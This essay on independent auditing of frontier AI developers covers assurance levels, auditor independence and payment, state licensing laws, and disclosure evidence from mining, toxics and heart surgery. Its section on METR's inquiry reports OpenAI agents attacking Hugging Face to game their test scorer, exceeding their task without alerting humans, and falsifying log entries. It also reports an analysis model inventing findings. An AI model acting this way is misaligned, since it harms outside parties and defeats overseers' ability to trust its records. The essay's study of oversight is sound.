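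An AAL-1 audit would be of little use for checking an annual safety report. Most of the important claims in such a report concern the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 conclusions reveal relatively little about the company as a whole. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. An auditor would need at least AAL-2 to confirm that a company had listed its deviations honestly, but could still miss deviations outside the sample.

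The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper's dates for those levels are also speculative, since it describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible.

### Why auditing one model is not enough

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company that made it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer has research versions, previews for business partners, custom copies for customers and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-known model may miss a more dangerous one.

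Test results from one set-up may not apply to the version customers use. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still give useful help to someone who splits the task across several. Good safeguards on a public product achieve little if the company stores the model's weights on poorly protected servers.

Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Unexplained hardware use may point to a model the company has not disclosed. The governance evidence covers who can approve a release and what incentives the writers of a safety document had. Knowing those incentives helps the auditor decide how far to trust the document.

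The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their argument. About 95% of the OpenAI agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an auditor who looked only at OpenAI's public products would not have examined it.

Auditing a whole company takes longer and exposes more secrets than auditing one part of it. An auditor with only a month might learn more by examining the most dangerous model closely than by reviewing every department quickly. Brundage and colleagues allow for audits of a single part, provided the auditor explains how the findings relate to the company as a whole.

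### When findings should expire

Some audit findings would remain valid regardless of later changes, such as a finding that Larkfield used three models too early last year. But a finding that its misuse filter works holds only for the settings the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the finding would no longer count until an auditor reviewed it. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and would review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened. Automated monitors would track what changes fastest, including the model's behaviour and settings.

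It is hard to decide which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on this. If every small update cancelled a finding, a company that updates its models weekly would almost never have a valid one. But if only a new model cancelled a finding, the company could remove a safeguard and the finding would remain valid. Companies would also be expected to tell auditors about coming changes, which would give the companies some control over when a review begins.

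An annual report could simply list the date and conditions beside each finding. Readers could then see, for example, that an auditor tested a filter in March on a model that the company replaced in May.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders this much access. An auditor could leak model weights, training methods or customers' data. A firm that audits several developers could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train its next model on them.

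Brundage and colleagues borrow most of their solutions from other fields. Auditors could work in the company's offices or on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Different auditors could examine different parts of the company, so that no one had all the sensitive information. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members can read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

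A sealed computing environment could run the auditor's tests without showing the questions to the company or the model's weights to the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems not in production use. An AI system could also summarise sensitive documents for the auditor and leave out the secrets, but the auditor would have to trust the summary.

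Cryptography might eventually reduce the need for trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. For example, it could show that a model has a certain property while keeping the weights secret. Such proofs still take too much computation to be practical at scale.

These arrangements protect what the auditor sees, but they don't show whether the company has left anything out. A zero-knowledge proof covers only the data the company put into it. Someone can disable a safety feature with a small change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for all computing power and paying rewards to whistleblowers, but they concede it will be hard to prove that nothing is missing. The public would also have to trust the auditor's judgement, because it would see only a summary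 of the evidence.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on deeper access to a company's records than is usual after such an incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

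The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

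The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to cheat on their test. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. Stealing solutions seems to have been a weaker motive. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. When an AI system picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely and noted that the two motives were often hard to separate.

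The agents had also misunderstood the test. They already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

#### What the return visits added

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators. At first it gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. It found this second set by searching for any agent that used the main message board.

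To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check resembles comparing Larkfield's release log with its server logs, but OpenAI supplied both sets of records. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered the message records before OpenAI copied them, although it considered this unlikely.

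The return visits also corrected misunderstandings. The investigators had thought that a word used throughout the messages was the name of a project phase, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. A report written after the first two days would have been considerably less reliable.

#### What the inquiry could not establish

Agents had falsified actions in the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases investigators found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This is a problem for any audit that relies on logs, because an honest company could hand over records that its own models had falsified. Brundage and colleagues had written in January that auditors would eventually have to plan for deception by machines as well as by people.

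The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. In its analysis, the model missed a large amount of data when preparing one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators caught these errors but expected that others remained, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

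METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That falls within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, so their figures may be too low for incidents that generate this much data.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards or its plans to fix them. The inquiry therefore can't show whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI followed its safety framework. METR did not verify OpenAI's own account of the incident or see it before publication.

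METR had already called for broader investigations. It wanted outsiders to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. But METR also discloses that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

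A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The commenter argued that if companies won't offer this voluntarily, the law should perhaps require it for incidents above a set severity. OpenAI's two further invitations greatly improved METR's evidence, but OpenAI didn't have to make them.

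## Who sets the standards and who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI chose who investigated the Hugging Face attack and agreed the questions with them. An auditor that a company picks and pays has a reason to please it, and may not dare report a breach, however strict the rules are. Even an independent auditor would achieve little if the rules required too little of the company, which is Gallagher's objection to auditing Anthropic against its thin compliance document.

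### Four ways to write the rules

Developers, who know their systems best, currently write their own safety frameworks. But Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulation contains few substantive standards for an auditor to apply beyond the company's own policy.

Gallagher prefers the way the United States sets accounting rules for companies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory levy, so a company that dislikes a new rule can't withhold its money.

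*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private firms. The government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of achieving it. Each developer would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators. The government would monitor the results and could withdraw a licence. This could work for frequent harms, such as fraud, because a lax regulator's clients would soon have a bad record. It is less convincing for rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one might both have perfect records until the first disaster.

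ARI wants the government to write the standards and examine the developers. Developers would give advice, but the regulator would decide. Federal teams would test the models, and a standing group of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect each company's practices. Private firms might one day help check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government would still decide whether the framework is good enough.

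| Arrangement | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules | Each developer | The developer, or an auditor it hires | Developers can write rules that are easy to pass |
| Private board under a public regulator | Technical experts | Private auditors | The experts may depend on the industry for their careers |
| Licensed private regulators | Competing firms | The same firms | Firms may attract clients by being lenient |
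| Government examination | The regulator | Government staff | Skilled staff are scarce, and politics may influence decisions |

xAI's old limit on lying, which the company wrote, broke and later dropped, illustrates the differences. Under an accounting-style board, xAI could have argued against the limit but could not have deleted it. In a market of private regulators, it could have shopped for the firm whose honesty test its models found easiest. ARI's regulator could have replaced the test with a better one, but could not have left the public with a smaller margin of safety than before. That last rule would be hard to apply, because two tests of honesty may measure such different things that nobody can say which is stricter.

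An independent board seems well suited to technical questions, such as how to count an agent-hour or what to do with test runs in which the model cheated. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and a government that can lose an election has a better claim to answer it. Government discretion needs limits too. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If the standards were published, developers would know what they had to do, and courts could judge whether a refusal followed them.

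### Objections from Dean Ball and TechNet

Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the lack of detailed requirements in California's SB 53 arguably a strength. Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and he wants technologists to lead.

Recent experience supports his point about speed. By May 2026, METR's time-horizon tests could no longer reliably measure the best models. If a legislature had written a pass mark on those tests into law a year earlier, it might already have had to amend the law. Under a fixed rule, companies may also train models to pass the test without making them safer.

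Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but replies that the companies' record shows the problem with letting them do it instead. Ball's argument is strong against putting a particular test in a statute, but much weaker against a statute that appoints a body to choose the tests and replace outdated ones. Ball also co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' auditing plan, which calls for lasting goals and changeable methods, as in US financial auditing. The plan has many authors, however, and warns that authorship does not imply agreement with all of it.

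TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected to Illinois bill SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors. Its representative Ninia Linero told legislators in May 2026 that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory limits. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* also reports the reply of Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House. He said legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the audits and had found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms able to do them.

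Didech didn't address TechNet's complaint that auditors had no agreed standard to apply, because a supply of capable firms doesn't create one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of a related bill, notes that Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For financial accounts, that phrase refers to a large body of written rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet.

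But much of an Illinois audit would be fairly objective. To check whether a company ran its promised tests before a release, an auditor mostly compares dates and records. The auditor needs judgement to decide whether a deviation was "material" or whether the company "substantially complied". The better response to TechNet is to start with the factual checks and have auditors label their judgements while a standard-setter works on standards for the rest.

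TechNet also signed a letter opposing California's AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the letter, auditors should have certification, enforceable duties and clear standards. An industry group may honestly think a particular register is badly designed, but if it opposes both the audits and the register, it is hard to see where auditors would get experience and certification.

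### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from a field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator.

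The economists worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants. They randomly put about half of them under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund, which did not depend on the plant's goodwill.
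- Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. If the auditors had merely been careless, their errors should have fallen on both sides of it.

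Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined index of air and water pollutants, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The owners had apparently concluded that cleaning up was cheaper than risking a penalty after an honest report.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all the changes together. Randomly assigned auditors might have been independent but lazy if nobody had back-checked their work. If auditors had been back-checked but not paid centrally, plants might have looked for ones who could fake readings more plausibly.

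The result also does not carry over directly to AI. A technician can put a probe in a chimney a second time and expect roughly the same number, but two teams auditing an AI developer might disagree without either being dishonest, and repeating the audit could cost $1 million or more. The experiment covered hundreds of plants, whereas only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety policies. If each of those companies were audited once a year and a regulator repeated a fifth of the audits, it would repeat only two or three a year, which is too few to establish that any one auditor is biased.

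A regulator could still recheck parts of many audits. It could rerun one test from each, or draw a new sample of 50 incident files and see whether a second auditor grades them the same way. The auditor would not know which part the regulator would pick, so the threat of a recheck would apply to all of its work.

Gujarat also had a numerical limit on pollution and a regulator with the power to punish plants that exceeded it. Without those, an accurate reading might have changed nothing. An auditor who truthfully reports that an AI developer's safeguard is weak will have less effect if there is no standard for how strong the safeguard should be.

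### Paying for an AI audit

Brundage and colleagues, and a standard for AI evaluators called AEF-1, say that payment should not depend on an audit's result. Brundage and colleagues think this is necessary but not enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. They list several other possible sources of payment, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and business customers in high-stakes fields. They don't recommend one, because there has been little research on which works best, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

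Insurers have an incentive to choose an accurate auditor, since they lose money if the auditor understates a risk. The incentive is strong for harms they would have to pay for, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. It is weaker for a catastrophe that costs far more than the policy's limit, because the insurer pays only up to the limit and the public bears the rest.

A central fund comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. In ARI's plan, developers would pay examination fees into a fund, and the regulator would pay the private verifiers. If the market matured, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk, and the government would assign a second to examine the same thing. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

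ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer. Other professions often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Under a 10% cap, an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten of them as clients, which is most of the industry. It would still need at least seven under a 15% cap. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could earn part of their income elsewhere.

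A developer can withhold access to its models as well as money. Evaluators who need a company's permission to see its next model have a reason to stay on good terms with it, whoever pays their salaries. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it worried about putting off other companies, and this affected some of its drafting. A central fund would not remove that pressure. A legal right of access would reduce it more, because the company could no longer respond to an unwelcome finding by refusing access.

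### Conflicts of interest and auditor shopping

Auditors may also own shares in the companies they audit. Many AI experts hold shares in frontier developers, and those who worked at a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any holdings. They also want public registers of auditors' financial ties. Indirect holdings are harder to avoid, since an ordinary index fund may include several AI companies.

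Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between a developer and a firm that audits it. An auditor who hopes to join the developer might go easy on it, and a former employee might be slow to see fault in systems that friends built. But a long wait would shrink an already small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest letting a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions under someone else's lead. They recognise that this person might then lead in name only, while the former employee does the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings would at least put a name on them.

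A developer that expects a bad report can look for a more agreeable auditor. Developers now negotiate each evaluation under a confidential contract, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Standard contracts would make switching auditors less useful by guaranteeing every auditor the same minimum access and right to publish. Disclosure would also help. A listed US company has to announce when it changes its financial auditor and describe any disagreements that came before. A similar notice in an annual safety report would let readers see that a developer had dismissed its auditor and hired a more agreeable one.

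Somebody must also inspect the auditors. After the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI that could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. This body might give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. It would be a nonprofit so that it could pay more than government salaries, but the government would approve its standards. To make capture harder, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could share the power to appoint them.

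ARI would have the government inspect the verifiers directly. The two plans also differ on liability for an auditor's serious mistakes. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to audit the most dangerous systems for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. ARI would protect private verifiers only while government examiners checked the same things, and would reduce that protection once the public depended mainly on a verifier's work. ARI's rule gives verifiers better incentives, but a firm with 30 employees and a client worth a trillion dollars may struggle to get insurance.

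### Licensing measures in California and Virginia

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can become a designated "independent verification organization". Applicants would have to show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for reasons including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. Designated organisations would report each year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence.

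The law explicitly makes hiring a designated auditor optional for developers. It also makes an audit relevant but not decisive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Developers might still want a designated auditor, because a good report could reassure a customer or a jury.

California's law is weaker on payment. A verifier may take "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses if neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. If a factory in Gujarat had chosen its own auditor, paid an ordinary fee and quietly stopped hiring auditors who reported high readings, it could have met this payment rule. The agency could still write stricter criteria on independence.

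Legislators had considered a more ambitious version in June, which would have created a seven-member commission to write standards, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The commission would have set one tier for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in every field from health care to transport. The final law has no commission, but the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may notice when a rival argues for standards that favor its own products, but their companies also have a common interest in easy standards.

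AB 1405, which California enacted alongside SB 813, creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. According to a legislative digest on CalMatters, written before the bill became law, auditors could not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit, or audit a company if another interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also could not punish their own employees for whistleblowing. The agency could investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The job rule applies only during the audit, so it would not stop an auditor from joining the company soon afterwards.

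Virginia has gone less far. HB 797 requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on such measures, expects a licensing bill in early 2027. It also reports that AB 1405 bars anyone not on California's register from offering or conducting an AI audit. This rule would keep out impostors, but slow or expensive registration could also keep out the university researchers Brundage and colleagues hope to recruit.

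In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a draft under which a federal centre would license verifiers, set conflict-of-interest rules for them and discipline them. With a national licence, verifiers would not have to qualify separately in each state.

### Whether enough auditors exist

Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". TechNet and three other business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in their letter on AB 1405. They had an interest in saying so, but ARI, which wants much stricter regulation, also finds no healthy market of private verifiers.

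In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. These groups also do research, so only some of their staff would be free for audits.

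METR relies on donations. In 2024 it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which gathers money from philanthropists for large projects. Donations keep METR from depending on developers' fees, although it accepts free computing credits from them. But donations don't grow automatically when a state requires more audits, and donors can have their own views on AI risk. Auditors who have to examine every large developer each year will need a steadier income.

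Didech's accounting firms could supply part of the workforce. They know how to sample records, trace an approval and test whether a control worked all year, which are the skills needed to answer most questions about deviations and missed deadlines. They would need help to judge whether a biology test had drawn out a model's full ability. Brundage and colleagues suggest joint teams in which one lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. They think broad coverage is probably achievable at their lower levels of assurance, but not at the highest.

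Suddenly requiring every developer to be audited could produce firms that sell quick approvals. But if legislators wait for the profession to mature first, few people will train as auditors, because no developer will have to buy an audit. Illinois legislators gave the market some time by moving the law's start from 2027 to 2028.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

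In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said he heard that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, but that he was given no details and nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. METR declined to comment.

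OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had violated policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said its investigation had found more than the researchers' public letter described, but did not say what else it had found.

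A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes the investigation. On 1 September, six days after METR's report came out, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny giving OpenAI's secrets to anyone outside the company.

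The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. OpenAI says that it had not approved the use of Signal and that this was one of the reasons for the dismissals. Korbak says he used both Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack to talk to Greenblatt, and he calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. They disagree about whether the researchers mishandled secrets and whether OpenAI used the messages as a pretext. Outsiders can't settle either question, because OpenAI has published no evidence and nobody can use deleted messages to prove their innocence. Wang's case doesn't fit either explanation neatly. She says she opened one sensitive email by mistake, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access was not the problem.

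The dismissals could weaken later audits even if OpenAI's account is correct. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear is plausible because nobody outside the investigation knows what the three did wrong. In the invented Larkfield audit, a tester who feared for her job might not have mentioned the copied biology scores.

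Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. An audit contract could name an approved channel, state which subjects are off limits and forbid the company from punishing staff for honest answers given through that channel. The company could still dismiss someone who leaked a model's design to a reporter. AB 1405 doesn't appear to protect staff who talk to auditors, since the whistleblower rule in its digest restrains auditors, not the developers they examine. OpenAI says it still intends to embed outside assessors and is finalising their contracts, which could include such rules.

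## Whether required reports changed conduct in other industries

Even an accurate report with an honest audit won't make a company safer unless someone acts on it. Investors might sell their shares in a company with a bad record, and customers might go to a competitor. A regulator could use the figures to decide which company to inspect. Someone suing over an accident could use them to show that the company knew about the danger. Employees might demand changes or leave. Managers might respond before any outsider does, because they hadn't seen the figures added up before or are ashamed to sign them.

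Required reports can fail to change conduct. Customers have little reason to leave over a risk that falls on other people, investors may not care until safety affects profits, and managers can improve a figure without improving the conduct behind it. Researchers have studied what happened after governments required public reports on mine safety, toxic pollution, heart surgery and online platforms. They have learned less about the effects of courts and employees, because none of these studies isolates them.

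### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) requires companies that operate mines to list safety violations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger.

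Almost all of this information was already public, because the federal mine inspectorate had posted its records online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore study what happened when companies had to repeat known facts in a document that investors read. It compared 2,726 mines whose owners file SEC reports to 23,533 mines whose owners don't, from 2002 to 2013. Anything that affected all mines equally, such as better equipment, would not change the difference between the two groups.

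After the rule took effect, citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the first group of mines relative to the second. Injuries fell by about 13%, or roughly one per million hours worked. The researchers counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled someone or kept them off work for at least a week, because mines can more easily hide minor ones. Coal mines covered by the rule also produced 7.1% less coal per hour of work, which raised their labour costs by an estimated 0.9% of revenue.

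Minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, also fell. This suggests that inspectors were not downgrading serious violations to spare companies the publicity, since downgrading would have increased minor citations. Christensen and colleagues also checked whether public anger after the explosion might have put more pressure on large listed companies than on private ones. They looked at a 2006 safety law, which Congress passed after a similar disaster and applied to every mine. Listed and private companies reacted alike to that law, which is some evidence against this explanation, although it comes from only one earlier episode.

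An article on Mondaq, written from the industry's perspective, objects that companies must disclose citations even if the inspectorate later reduces or withdraws them, as it often does. Including those citations may make one year's count unfair to a particular company, but it can't explain why fewer miners were hurt.

The rule made a difference even though it repeated public information. Before the rule, a reader of the inspectorate's website would have had to trace the Bridger coal mine's ownership through several subsidiaries to reach the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway. Under the rule, Berkshire's own annual report for 2014 listed 47 serious citations at Bridger's underground mine. The rule also required top managers to certify these figures every quarter, including managers who might never have looked at the website.

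There is some evidence that investors noticed. Share prices fell an average of 0.41% in the two days around an imminent-danger notice, and about 2% after the first notice from a company that went on to file several. Mutual funds also sold more of their holdings when a company filed such a notice than when the order appeared only on the inspectorate's website. But the average price fall was only marginally statistically significant, and about three-quarters of the companies never filed a notice. Christensen and colleagues could not measure how much managers' concern for their reputations contributed, and warn that the results may not apply to companies without traded shares.

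Much of an annual AI safety report would also repeat facts from system cards and incident notices. The mining study suggests that collecting such facts in one place, under the company's name, can still affect its conduct. However, mine owners were reporting citations written by federal inspectors, while AI developers would mostly be reporting their own findings.

### Toxic emissions that fell on paper

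Since 1987, US factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes their figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. The reported falls are far larger than those in mining. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, an early review by Congress's audit office, found that reported releases had dropped by 1.7 billion pounds since 1988. According to ENR's *EPA Data Says Industrial Toxin Release is Down*, reported releases into the air fell by a further 57% between 2007 and 2017.

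It is less clear how much the pollution itself fell. GAO found it difficult to tell whether the reductions were valid and permanent. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reported air emissions with readings from EPA pollution monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. A monitor may also pick up pollution from other sources, so a mismatch does not prove that any one plant lied, but it does mean that readers can't assume the reported totals are accurate.

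Some errors make companies look worse than they are. A ProPublica reporter checked figures in the inventory that seemed to show dangerous emissions in Portland and found that they were false. The figures were on the EPA's website for anyone to see, yet there had been no public outcry or enforcement. Apparently, nobody who would have acted on the figures or corrected them had seen them.

Changes in what plants must report also make the trend harder to measure. The Mackinac Center, a free-market advocacy group, notes that the EPA expanded the list of chemicals in 1995 from about 300 to more than 600. Readers can still track the original chemicals separately.

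Even if toxic releases really fell, disclosure might not have been the cause. The duty to report applied nationwide, so researchers have no obvious comparison group like the mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. The economist Linda Bui addressed this by studying oil refineries in states with different rules on toxic chemicals, and how they responded to regulation of other pollutants. She concluded that public disclosure may have contributed to the fall in reported releases but did not cause it alone.

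### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Pennsylvania did the same in November 1992, and from that year both states also published results for individual surgeons. Several studies found that death rates among New York's bypass patients then fell sharply, and concluded that the reports had improved care.

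Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, offered a different explanation. A surgeon knows things about a patient that the state's risk adjustment misses, and can improve a published score by turning away people who are sicker than their records suggest. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients for bypass surgery.

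To test this, the researchers followed elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose these patients. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

The report cards raised the share of heart attack patients who had a bypass by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, but all of the increase went to healthier patients, who got no measurable benefit from the extra operations. Among sicker patients, those who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points. Deaths in this group also rose in one version of the analysis, but not significantly in another.

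When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had the operation, as earlier studies had done, the death rate appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The published figure improved while sicker patients with heart disease did worse.

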